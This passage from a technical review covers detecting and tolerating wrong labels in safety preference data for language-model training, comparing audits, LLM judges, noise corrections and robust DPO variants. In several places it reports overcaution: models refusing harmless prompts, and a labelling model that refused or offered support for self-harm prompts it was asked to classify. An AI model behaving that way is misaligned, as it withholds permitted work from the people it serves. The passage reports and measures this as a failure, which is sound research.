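A visible label can sway annotators, which was also a concern with the ATBench review. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether items recommended by language models exist in a catalogue. Its labelling form showed an LLM judge's verdict, which, according to the paper, pulls human labels towards the judge. Even in a blind audit, annotators may learn to recognise the generator's style. Including some pairs where the rewrite is clearly safer would show whether they are choosing originals out of habit.

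A single random sample can miss a category in which most labels are wrong. In the earlier example, where 4% of pairs were about doses, a random sample of 200 would include only about eight of them. The developer should therefore sample each combination of corruption type and topic separately, and calculate the overall noise rate as

$$r = \sum_k w_k\, r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the noise rate in group $k$ and $w_k$ is that group's share of the dataset. The samples should come from the final dataset, since filtering for difficulty can raise the noise rate.

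Each rate also needs a confidence interval. If annotators find 8 wrong labels in 100 pairs, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 4% to 15%. If they find none, the true rate could still be almost 4%. Checking 100 pairs for each combination of four corruption types and ten topics takes 4,000 comparisons, or 8,000 with two annotators per pair. Developers therefore have good reason to want an LLM judge's help.

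### Correcting a judge's count

Suppose a judge flags 14% of the pairs in a dataset as wrongly labelled. The noise rate may be higher or lower, because the judge misses some bad pairs and flags some good ones. Let $\theta$ be the true noise rate, $q_1$ the share of bad pairs that the judge flags (its *sensitivity*) and $q_0$ the share of good pairs that it clears (its *specificity*). The share of all pairs that it flags is then

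$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

The first term counts the bad pairs it catches and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for the noise rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges. To estimate the two error rates, the developer compares the judge's verdicts with human labels on a *calibration set*. If the judge catches 70% of bad pairs and clears 94% of good ones, the noise rate is

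$$\frac{0.14 + 0.94 - 1}{0.70 + 0.94 - 1} = \frac{0.08}{0.64} = 12.5\%.$$

In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, the numbers are:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad pairs | 875 | 375 | 1,250 |
| Good pairs | 525 | 8,225 | 8,750 |
| All pairs | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

Dropping the flagged pairs leaves 375 bad ones among 8,600, a noise rate of about 4.4%. The judge flagged 14% of pairs, which was close to the true rate only because its false alarms roughly offset the bad pairs it missed. A judge can therefore estimate the overall rate well and still be unreliable about individual pairs. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, 8 false positives and 16 false negatives likewise shifted the judge's overall rate by just 4 percentage points.

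#### How precise is the correction?

Suppose the calibration set is a random sample of 400 pairs from the same dataset, and 50 of them are bad. The corrected estimate then has a margin of error of a little over ±4 percentage points. Using the human labels without the judge gives the same estimate, 12.5%, with a smaller margin of about ±3.2 points.

The correction is more useful when the calibration set isn't a random sample of the dataset, for instance when the developer reuses one from an earlier project. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reuse assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new material. For a calibration set that does come from the same source, the paper also considers an estimator called PPI++:

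$$\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(p - p_{\text{cal}}).$$

The estimate starts with the human noise rate in the calibration set, $\bar{Y}_{\text{cal}}$, and adjusts it according to how often the judge flags pairs in the full dataset ($p$) compared with the calibration set ($p_{\text{cal}}$). $\lambda$ sets the size of the adjustment. In this example, the best $\lambda$ is a little under 0.6, and the margin of error shrinks to about 2.6 points, the same as if people had checked just over 600 pairs.

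The Rogan-Gladen correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. If a judge flags 40% of bad pairs and passes 70% of good ones, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one point in the flagged share moves the estimate by ten points. The estimate can even be negative if a reasonably good judge flags a smaller share of pairs than its estimated false-alarm rate. For one catalogue, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

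#### Errors that the judge shares with the generator

A judge may make the same mistakes as the generator, especially if both come from the same model family. For example, if the generator wrongly treats the deletion of a repeated warning as dangerous, the judge may make the same error and approve the wrong pair.

The estimate is unreliable if the calibration set comes from a different generator. Suppose the judge catches 70% of bad pairs in the calibration set but only 40% in the new dataset, where the true noise rate is 20%. It flags 12.8% of the new pairs, and the correction turns this into 10.6%, about half the true rate. Blind human labels on the new generator's output would show the judge's lower sensitivity. But the judge would still miss the same bad pairs, which would mostly contain errors that the judge and the generator share.

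Adding a second model from another family can help find wrong pairs. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated programming tasks and chose the expected output for each test by a vote among several candidate solutions. On 500 existing tasks with known outputs, votes among four solutions from DeepSeek-R1 were right 89.9% of the time. Replacing two of these with solutions from a Qwen3 model raised the figure to 92.6%, removing about a quarter of the errors. In another of the paper's experiments, four solutions from DeepSeek-R1 reached 94.4%, so results also depend on which tasks the researchers sample.

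Models from the same company don't always favour each other. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge was slightly stricter with a generator from its own vendor on one catalogue, but the difference was one item in 14, so it isn't evidence of a general pattern.

### Faults that a program can detect

A simple filter can catch some wrong labels without a judge. Wu and colleagues had people check 150 of their generated tasks and found wrong test outputs in 12.7%. Of the incorrect labels, 94% arose because the task asked for a function without specifying a standard input and output format, and the pipeline recorded an empty expected output. The team then added a filter that rejects such tests.

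If the filter catches every case, the remaining error rate should be below 1%. This estimate is based on about one remaining error in 130 tasks, so the true rate could be around 4%. The labels are also for tests, where a missing output is an obvious fault, and preference labels may not have one dominant fault.

The audit was still valuable because it examined the team's own data. The voting method had been wrong for about 5% of test outputs on existing tasks. That rate isn't directly comparable to the audit's, because the audit counted tasks and each task has several tests, but a developer relying on the 5% figure might never have discovered the empty outputs.

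A program could search corrupted safety data for rewrites that match the original, stop mid-sentence or contain a refusal where the generator should have written dangerous advice. If the generator reports deleting the warning from the ibuprofen answer, the program could also search the rewrite for the word "bleeding". This search would catch many warnings left in the answer but miss one that says "ibuprofen can damage your stomach". It also wouldn't show whether a deleted sentence about doses was good or dangerous advice.

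### Labels with a recorded derivation

Another approach breaks the labelling decision into steps that people can inspect. In Symbolic Preference Labeling, which Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, introduce, a language model classifies ten attributes of a prompt and response. For example, it records the topic, whether the prompt asks for ordered steps and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules turn these attributes into one of five verdicts, from best to worst:

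1. helpful compliance
2. justified refusal
3. partial compliance
4. unjustified refusal
5. harmful compliance

The response with the better verdict becomes the chosen one. A pair gets no label if the verdicts are equal or no rule covers one of the responses. Because the pipeline stores every attribute, anyone can recompute the label without running the model again. The researchers reproduced all 465 labels in their dataset this way and used a logic solver to confirm that the rules never give conflicting verdicts.

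A reproducible label can still be wrong. Suppose a user asks how to support a friend who self-harms. If the model classifies the topic as self-harm and the question as a request for a method, the rules treat any substantive answer as harmful compliance and a refusal as justified, so they flip the label every time.

#### Comparison with people

Six people classified 200 prompts, and the researchers compared the attributes the model assigned with the most common human answer. The model produced usable output for 192 prompts (96%), but all eight failures were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. In those eight cases, the model refused or offered support instead of classifying the prompt, so more than a third of this important category was lost.

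Among usable outputs, the model's labels matched people's on 93.7% of prompts for whether the user wanted a specific method, but on only 76.4% for whether the user wanted ordered steps. In all 43 disagreements about steps, the model labeled the prompt as a request for steps and people did not. Under the rules, such an error can turn an ordinary question about a sensitive topic into one that should be refused. The comparison didn't cover response attributes or the final preference labels.

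#### Results after training

Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma-4-12B-it with DPO on the 465 pairs. Across five runs, the trained model refused an average of 40.8% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and 85.0% of 655 toxic prompts. They note that these rates can't show that the method improved the model.

In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers had the model that assigned the attributes also judge the responses directly. Its labels reversed the rule-based ones on 93 of 443 pairs. Only one order can be correct for each pair, so at least one of the two sets must contain 47 or more wrong labels, or over 10%. A model trained on the rule-based labels refused 40.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 45.6% for one trained on the judge's labels. Both refused toxic prompts at almost the same rate.

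Reversing a fifth of the labels changed over-refusal by about five percentage points. The lower rate doesn't prove that the rule-based labels were more accurate, because the study has no human verdicts on the 93 disputed pairs. Those pairs would be a good place to start a human review, since a reviewer could use the stored attributes to see which attribute or rule led to each label.

### Clues inside a reward model

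Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used the internal activity of reward models to look for bad pairs. They trained models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety pairs, then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as many separate features, with only a few active at a time. Some of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as one that responds to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

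The team selected features that differed strongly between chosen and rejected responses, then had GPT-4o rate how relevant each was to safety. They kept 32 features and used them to score every pair. A low score means the chosen response looks less safe than the rejected one, relative to other pairs. The table shows the reward models' safety scores on RewardBench after the team removed 4% of pairs and retrained the models.

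| Pairs removed | 1-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 94.86 |
| 4%, at random | 92.97 | 94.32 |
| 4%, by the reward model's scores | 92.84 | 94.46 |
| 4%, by safety features | 94.20 | 96.46 |

The gains are modest compared with the variation between training runs. Flipping 0.5% of labels at random raised the smaller model's score to 93.24, probably by chance. The paper also gives two different scores, 95.95 and 94.83, for the larger model with 8% of pairs removed. But in the main results, the safety features scored higher than both other methods at every removal level from 2% to 10%, so the improvement is unlikely to be due only to chance.

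A better score doesn't prove that the removed pairs had wrong labels; they could have been correct but unhelpful for training. On corrupted data, the method would probably find flips more easily than false contrasts, because it removes the lowest-scoring pairs first and two equally safe responses should score near zero.

### Differences in perplexity

An older method, PerpCorrect, uses the probability that a model assigns to each response. Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (2024), calculate

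$$d = \log \text{PPL}(\text{chosen}) - \log \text{PPL}(\text{rejected}),$$

where PPL is the perplexity of the prompt and response together. A high $d$ means that the model finds the chosen response less likely than the rejected one, which suggests a flip.

The difference is useful only after the model has learned some preferences. The team therefore trained a copy of the model on about 50 pairs with known correct labels, then over several rounds added the pairs with the clearest differences. Finally, they swapped the labels that looked flipped.

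With 40% of the labels in a dataset called Golden HH flipped at random, a Llama 2 model trained with ordinary DPO ranked 53.2% of test pairs correctly, compared with 94.9% after correction. On the harder OASST1 dataset, a smaller model improved from 52.4% to 68.5%. The method needs enough clean pairs to start from. In a separate test on Golden HH, accuracy was 81.4% with 10 clean pairs and 95.4% with 50.

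Random flips suit this method because they don't depend on which response is the original. In a failed corruption, the chosen response is always the original, so a model that has learned to prefer originals could treat the pair as correctly labelled. Swapping also doesn't fix false contrasts.

| Method | Errors it finds most easily | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blind human audit | Any type, including unexpected ones | Bad pairs outside the sample |
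| LLM judge | Clear flips | Errors it shares with the generator |
| Program | Unchanged, empty or cut-off responses | Errors of meaning |
| Recorded derivation | A doubtful attribute or rule behind a label | Distinctions that the attributes don't capture |
| Internal features | Flips on safety | False contrasts |
| Perplexity | Random flips | False contrasts and errors that follow the source of the text |

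### Does checking improve the trained model?

One recent comparison seems to suggest that verification makes little difference. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer factual questions about politics. They used *boundary pairs*, each made up of two prompts on the same subject, one to answer and one to refuse. In one pair, the first prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy, and the second is a request for an argument that enforcement of the policy was malicious.

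Adding data from the harmless side reduced refusals of similar harmless prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals on the harmful side fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The team then compared two versions of the harmless data, which shared 4,961 prompts. The first had 4,986 unchecked responses, and the second had 5,000 responses that WildGuard, a safety classifier, had confirmed were not refusals. The paper reports "no significant further improvement" from the second.

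That comparison can't rule out a benefit. The team calculated no confidence intervals, and the refusal rate on these harmless prompts varied by up to 6.5 percentage points between repeated runs of the same recipe. The rate was also already near 4%, which left little room for improvement.

The unchecked data probably contained few refusals. The paper doesn't report the number, but the same check rejected only 63 of 12,018 responses (0.5%) to another set of harmless prompts. At that rate, the unchecked data would have contained about 26 refusals. WildGuard checked only for refusals, so an inaccurate or biased answer could still pass.

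The training method may have limited the damage further. Boundary pairs are pairs of prompts, not preference pairs, and the harmless data was used to keep the model close to its original behaviour. A stray refusal in such data doesn't teach the model to rank refusals above answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about a preference dataset in which one label in eight is wrong.

PerpCorrect shows more clearly how the benefit of correction depends on the amount of noise, though only for artificially flipped labels. On Golden HH, correction raised the accuracy of ordinary DPO by 5 percentage points when 10% of labels were flipped and by 42 points when 40% were. When Kong and colleagues combined it with a training loss that already accounted for flipped labels, correction slightly reduced accuracy at 10% and raised it by about 5 points at 40%.

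### What filtering throws away

Filtering can also remove difficult examples that a model needs. López-Ávila and colleagues first gave Qwen3-8B one attempt to refuse each harmful prompt and kept only the refusals that WildGuard confirmed. This filter removed 8,009 of 40,293 prompts, or 19.9%. When they retried with stronger instructions, only 79 prompts still had no accepted refusal. They suggest that the prompts lost at first may have been the hardest.

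Filtering can also remove more prompts from some categories than from others. The same team generated prompts meant to sound dangerous but be harmless, then removed those that WildGuard classified as harmful. This filter removed 0.8% of prompts based on words with two meanings, 3.5% of those with political metaphors, and 6.3% of those with journalistic or satirical exaggeration. Some of the removed prompts may have been harmful, but others may have been the harmless prompts most needed to train a model to avoid over-refusal.

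Shi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their safety scores peaked when they removed 4% of pairs. They think heavier filtering discards rare boundary cases, though they didn't examine the removed pairs to check. Wu and colleagues discarded far more, about 36.9% of their tasks, because GPT-5 failed every test on them. They assumed such tasks were probably faulty, but some may have been too hard.

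In the earlier example, the judge wrongly flagged 525 of 8,750 good pairs, or 6%. If 1,500 of the good pairs were hard and the judge flagged 300 of those, dropping all flagged pairs would remove 20% of the good hard pairs and only about 3% of the good easy ones.

Generating a replacement for each flagged pair keeps the prompt in the dataset but can add errors. Suppose that 80% of corruptions fail for a particular prompt, and the judge still catches 70% of failures and clears 94% of sound pairs. Then 56% of the attempts that pass will be failures, regardless of how many times the generator tries. Retrying until something passes would therefore fill the hardest part of the dataset with errors that the judge missed.

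A safer option is to have people review the flagged pairs. In the example, this means 1,400 comparisons, or about 47 hours at two minutes each. Reviewers could keep the 525 good pairs and swap the labels in any flipped pairs. In document retrieval, similar relabelling worked better than discarding. The 375 bad pairs that the judge cleared would still be in the dataset, so reviewers should also check a random sample of cleared pairs.

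## Which training losses tolerate wrong labels?

No check finds every mislabelled pair, so researchers have also designed losses that limit the damage from the remaining errors. Most of these losses assume that a small share of the labels has been swapped at random. Failed corruptions don't fit this assumption well, because the two responses are usually equally good and the label always favours the original.

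### Two corrections for random flips

Let $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ be the ordinary DPO loss for a pair with margin $m$. Swapping the label changes the loss to $\ell(-m)$. The two basic corrections combine these losses using an assumed flip rate $\varepsilon$.

Eric Mitchell, one of the creators of DPO, proposed the first in 2023. It applies *label smoothing* to DPO and goes by the name cDPO, for conservative DPO:

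$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

If a label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the model should be 90% confident in it. cDPO's smoothed loss is lowest at that confidence, which corresponds to a margin of 2.2. A model that memorises a swapped pair under plain DPO can keep widening the margin in the wrong direction, but under cDPO, widening it past 2.2 increases the loss.

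Label smoothing limits overconfidence but doesn't correct for flipped labels. If 10% of the labels are flipped, smoothing by 10% has the same effect on average as an 18% flip rate, and the margin that minimizes the loss falls from 2.2 to 1.5.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed the second correction, robust DPO or rDPO, in 2024. It subtracts the swapped loss instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

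To see why this works, take a pair that has margin $m$ when correctly labelled. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label is correct and the formula applies as written. With probability $\varepsilon$ the label is swapped, and $m$ and $-m$ change places. The average of the two cases is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m) - \varepsilon\ell(-m)\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-m) - \varepsilon\ell(m)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m).$$

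The terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel, and those in $\ell(m)$ add up to $(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)$. Averaged over many pairs, the loss therefore equals the one that correct labels would have given, so it is *unbiased*. This holds only if the assumed flip rate is right and the flips don't depend on the content of the pair.

For a pair with a margin of 2 and a flip rate of 0.1, the plain loss $\ell(2)$ is 0.127 and $\ell(-2)$ is 2.127. The smoothed loss is 0.9 × 0.127 + 0.1 × 2.127 = 0.327, and the unbiased loss is (0.9 × 0.127 − 0.1 × 2.127) / 0.8 = −0.123.

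The negative value isn't a mistake. Because $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, the two corrections can also be written as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = \ell(m) + \varepsilon m, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

Smoothing adds a penalty that grows with the margin, whereas rDPO subtracts such a term from the loss. As the margin widens, $\ell(m)$ approaches zero, but the rDPO loss keeps falling by 0.125 per unit of margin, so it has no lower bound. With unlimited data, the swapped pairs would offset this decrease. With a small dataset, a model that can memorise individual pairs can lower the loss indefinitely by widening the margin on all of them, including the swapped ones.

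### Losses that discount surprising labels

Other losses give less weight to labels that contradict what the model has learned. Dr. DPO, which dates from 2024, replaces the average loss with

$$-\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell(m)/\beta'}\big],$$

where the constant $\beta'$ controls how strongly it discounts pairs with a high loss. In effect, it multiplies each pair's usual weight by a factor proportional to $e^{-\ell(m)/\beta'}$. When $\beta'$ is 1, that factor is about 20 times larger at a margin of 3 than at −3. ROPO, also from 2024, combines a loss designed for noisy labels with repeated filtering, which removes suspicious pairs during training.

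*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a loss called UDPO from the probability of observing a label. If the model gives the chosen response a probability $p = \sigma(m)$ of being better, and a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped, the probability of the observed label is $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$. Apart from a constant, UDPO is the negative logarithm of this probability.

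The table compares the weight each loss gives a pair at an assumed flip rate of 10%. The cDPO and rDPO columns use formulas from *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). A negative weight means training narrows the margin.

| Margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
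| −6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.02 |

UDPO gives almost no weight to a pair at a margin of −6. This is useful if the label is wrong, but the model also learns little from correctly labelled pairs that it gets badly wrong. rDPO gives pairs at this margin slightly more weight than DPO, and relies on the correctly labelled pairs to outweigh the swapped ones.

#### A comparison at three flip rates

Wang and colleagues compared six losses on two datasets, HH (helpful dialogue) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). They flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random and tuned the settings for each loss. GPT-5 compared the trained model's responses with those of the supervised model it started from. The table gives the win rates for Llama-3.2-3B. IPO is an older variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin.

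| Loss | HH, 0% | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | TL;DR, 0% | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| cDPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

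Label smoothing hardly helped, as expected, because it leaves the flipped labels in place. rDPO, Dr. DPO and UDPO all did much better than DPO with 40% of labels flipped. UDPO had the highest average, but Dr. DPO beat it by almost six points on TL;DR at that noise level.

On TL;DR, most of the losses also beat DPO by about 14 points when no labels had been flipped. Wang and colleagues point out that the original datasets already contain noise, but the losses may also have helped in ways unrelated to wrong labels, such as by changing how far training moves the model.

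UDPO has a practical advantage over rDPO because, according to the paper's theory, overestimating the flip rate does no harm. If the assumed rate is 20% and the true rate is 10%, the model still ends up fully confident in the better response. But the theory assumes that every pair has a definite winner. If careful annotators preferred one response 85% of the time without making mistakes, UDPO with an assumed rate of 20% would still push the model towards certainty.

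#### The cost of filtering clean data

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with ROPO on Nectar-60k, a relatively clean dataset, and used a reward model to compare its responses with those of DPO trained on the same data. ROPO won only 25.9% of comparisons with the original labels, but 56.5% when 20% of the labels were flipped and 69.3% when 30% were.

ROPO's filtering probably removed useful pairs from the clean data. That may not be the whole explanation, because ROPO matched DPO on another clean dataset and beat it on UltraFeedback. A developer should therefore estimate the noise rate before choosing a method like ROPO.

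### Separating flips from near-ties

Training should reverse the preference in a flipped pair and ignore a false contrast. Two methods from 2026 try to tell these cases apart during training, using the model's own margins.

#### wDPO

*wDPO* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the loss in two steps. After the first 30% of training, it looks in each batch for pairs whose labels the model strongly contradicts, and mixes into their loss some of the loss they would have with the labels swapped. It picks the pairs with the most negative margins $m$, because a swap would lower the loss by $\ell(m) - \ell(-m) = -m$. It then takes the 30% of pairs with the highest remaining losses and reduces those losses towards the cutoff for that group. This second step is meant for ambiguous pairs, whose two responses are nearly indistinguishable.

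The team trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF with randomly flipped labels. The table shows the share of responses to the test prompts that MD-Judge, a safety classifier, classified as harmful. Before training, this share was 73.3%.

| Loss | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.1% | 60.8% | 66.3% | 69.1% |
| cDPO | 60.3% | 66.2% | 67.0% | 71.3% |
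| rDPO | 57.8% | 59.0% | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 17.0% | 19.9% | 24.6% | 32.0% |
| wDPO | 13.0% | 17.0% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

wDPO gave the safest model at every flip rate, but most of its lead over DPO was already there without any added flips. Raising the flip rate from 0% to 30% increased harmful responses by 12 points with DPO, 9 with wDPO and 8 with rDPO. By that measure, wDPO was only slightly more tolerant of flips than DPO. A second classifier, Nemotron Safety Guard, put the harmful share with no added flips at 19.2% for DPO and 3.0% for wDPO, so the size of the gain also depends on the judge. The benchmarks didn't test for over-refusal, which could account for some of the apparent improvement in safety.

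When each method was used alone, reducing high losses helped more than partly swapping labels. The swapping step can correct labels by an average of up to 30% per pair in each batch. If training reaches that limit, as seems likely from the formulas, at least 30% of pairs receive some correction even when far fewer labels are wrong. Raising the limit too far reduced performance, which the team attributes to corrections reaching pairs that were "merely hard or near-ties".

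#### PLC-DPO

PLC-DPO treats each label as possibly *clean*, *flipped* or *tied*. It scores each pair by subtracting a running average from the pair's margin $m$ and dividing by a running standard deviation. A high score counts as evidence for a clean label, a low score for a flip, and a score near zero for a tie. Training mixes three losses according to that evidence: $\ell(m)$ for clean, $\ell(-m)$ for flipped and $\log(1+e^{|m|})$ for tied. The tie loss is lowest at a margin of zero, which is the right target for a false contrast.

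With 20% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, the average weight on the "flipped" state was 0.47 for the flipped pairs and 0.20 for the others, so the method separated them moderately well. On two clean datasets it performed about as well as DPO, while ROPO's performance dropped sharply on one of them. The paper also tests a baseline called rDPO, but the source it cites for rDPO is a study of length bias, so the rDPO results may not apply to the unbiased loss.

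Cho and colleagues also ran the closest existing test to false contrasts. They replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% with no pairs replaced to 68.5% with 30% replaced. RE-PO, which allows only for correct and flipped labels, reached 51.6%.

The tie state may not deserve the credit. When the researchers applied a model trained on the original data to the set with 30% ties, it gave these average weights:

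| Pairs | Clean | Flipped | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added ties | 0.711 | 0.194 | 0.094 |
| Other pairs | 0.789 | 0.127 | 0.084 |

The weight for "tied" barely changed, while the weight for "flipped" rose much more. This is because the method gives a score of zero to a pair with an average margin, not to a pair with a margin of zero. Once the model has learned most pairs, the average margin is well above zero, so a real tie scores below zero and looks like a flipped pair.

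The paper doesn't report results on the tie test with the tie state removed. On the original UltraFeedback data, removing the tie state from a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered the average win rate by 1.4 points, while removing the flipped state lowered it by 7.4 points.

### Errors that depend on the pair

Real labelling errors are rarely spread evenly. FA-DPO, the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimates a separate flip rate for each pair. Its loss is the same as UDPO's, apart from a constant, but the flip rate comes from a second model, a logistic regression on the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the language model, and the rewards implied by DPO. Swapping the two responses leaves these features unchanged, so they can't be used to tell which response the label favours.

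A pair with an estimated flip rate of 50% gets no weight, and training reverses direction for pairs above 50%. The flip-rate model trains first for an initial period, then alternates with the language model.

Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO with label flips that depended on such features. At a 40% flip rate on UltraFeedback, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with FA-DPO ranked 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 65.0% for DPO. Its win rate against the supervised model was 68.5%, compared with 56.1% for DPO. In the same setting, rDPO ranked 64.0% of pairs correctly, slightly below DPO, although it had done well against random flips in the comparison by Wang's team. rDPO's correction assumes that content doesn't affect which labels are flipped.

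The test favoured FA-DPO in two ways. The injected errors came from a logistic model, the same kind that FA-DPO uses to estimate them. The team also removed pairs with similar scores before flipping any labels, which reduced the training set from about 61,000 pairs to 42,000 and so excluded most of the pairs likely to be false contrasts.

#### A consistent preference for shorter answers

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) propose GAPO, which tests how fragile each pair's margin is. For each batch, GAPO shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average margin. It then gives less weight to the pairs whose own margins fall furthest.

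The team trained Pythia-2.8B on the Anthropic HH data with either random label flips or flips selected by length so that the labels favoured shorter answers. The table shows how often the models trained with length-dependent flips ranked test pairs correctly.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
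| 30% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

With 40% random flips, the figures were 57.0%, 58.8% and 59.8%, so the same share of wrong labels did more harm when the errors followed a pattern. With these patterned errors, Dr. DPO was worse than both DPO and chance from 20% onwards. A plausible reason is that the model first learned that shorter answers win, and Dr. DPO then gave less weight to the correctly labelled pairs that contradicted this. GAPO did better, but at 40% it was no better than DPO.

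GAPO doesn't identify wrong labels reliably either. In a run with 20% of labels flipped at random, 30.1% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth had flipped labels, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth. So about 70% of the pairs it discounted most were correctly labelled. GAPO also takes roughly twice as long per training step as SimPO, the simpler method it builds on.

### What these losses would do with failed corruptions

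These 2026 studies flipped existing labels or, in the tie test, added pairs with equal scores. None of them trained on machine-corrupted responses, so the predictions in the table come from the formulas. The middle column assumes that both responses are equally safe and that the original is always chosen.

| Method | Failed corruption | True hard negative that the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
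| cDPO | Learns to favour the original, up to a limit | Learns it, up to the same limit |
| rDPO | Learns to favour the original, without limit | Gives it extra weight |
| Dr. DPO and UDPO | Learn to favour the original | Discount it, heavily if the margin is very negative |
| ROPO | Probably keeps the pair once the model favours the original | May remove it |
| wDPO | Weakens the push while the pair's loss is high | May partly reverse it |
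| PLC-DPO | May reverse it while its margin is low, then reinforces it if the margin becomes high | May reverse it |
| FA-DPO | Ignores it only if the estimated flip rate is 50% | May discount or reverse it if it resembles flipped pairs |
| GAPO | Barely discounts it if the two texts are nearly identical | Treats it the same way |

The methods that infer label errors from the margin have the same weakness as PerpCorrect. Once the model has learned to favour original text, a pair with a failed corruption looks correctly labelled.

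Before that point, it looks like a hard negative. In the earlier example, 920 ibuprofen pairs had lost their only warning and 80 had lost a repeated one. At one stage of training, the margin was 3 for the first group and 0.8 for the second, which gives an average of about 2.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.6. The 80 failed pairs are therefore more than three standard deviations below average, so PLC-DPO would probably treat them as flips and train the model against repeating the warning.

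That would do little harm here. It would do more if the rejected responses in the 80 pairs were instead missing their only warning about a rare drug interaction that the model hadn't learned yet. Those pairs could have the same low margin, and reversing them would teach the model to leave the warning out.

#### Using the results of an audit

A developer with human labels can use them to set flip rates instead of inferring every rate from the margin. In the earlier dose example, 60% of the labels in one category were flipped. If a blind audit had found this, the developer could have fixed the flip rate in FA-DPO's loss at 0.6 for that category, which would have reversed the direction of training there. The flip-rate model might not learn this rate by itself, because its features don't include the topic.

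For a confirmed false contrast, smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ gives the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\ell(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ell(-m)$, which is lowest at a margin of zero. The tie labels in Crome have the same target. UDPO and FA-DPO would ignore the pair at that rate, while the smoothed loss pulls the margin back towards zero if other pairs have widened it.

The difference matters when an audit finds only some of the failures. Suppose reviewers find 20 of the 80 pairs with a deleted repeat. If the developer removes those 20, the other 60 still push the preference for repetition, $v$, upwards without limit. If the developer keeps them as ties, the two groups balance when

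$$60\,\sigma(-v) = 20\,\big(\sigma(v) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big),$$

which gives $v \approx 1.9$. With 60 of the 80 labelled as ties, $v$ settles at about 0.5. At a small $\beta$, even a margin of 0.5 can make a model repeat itself almost every time, so reviewers would still need to find most of the failed pairs.

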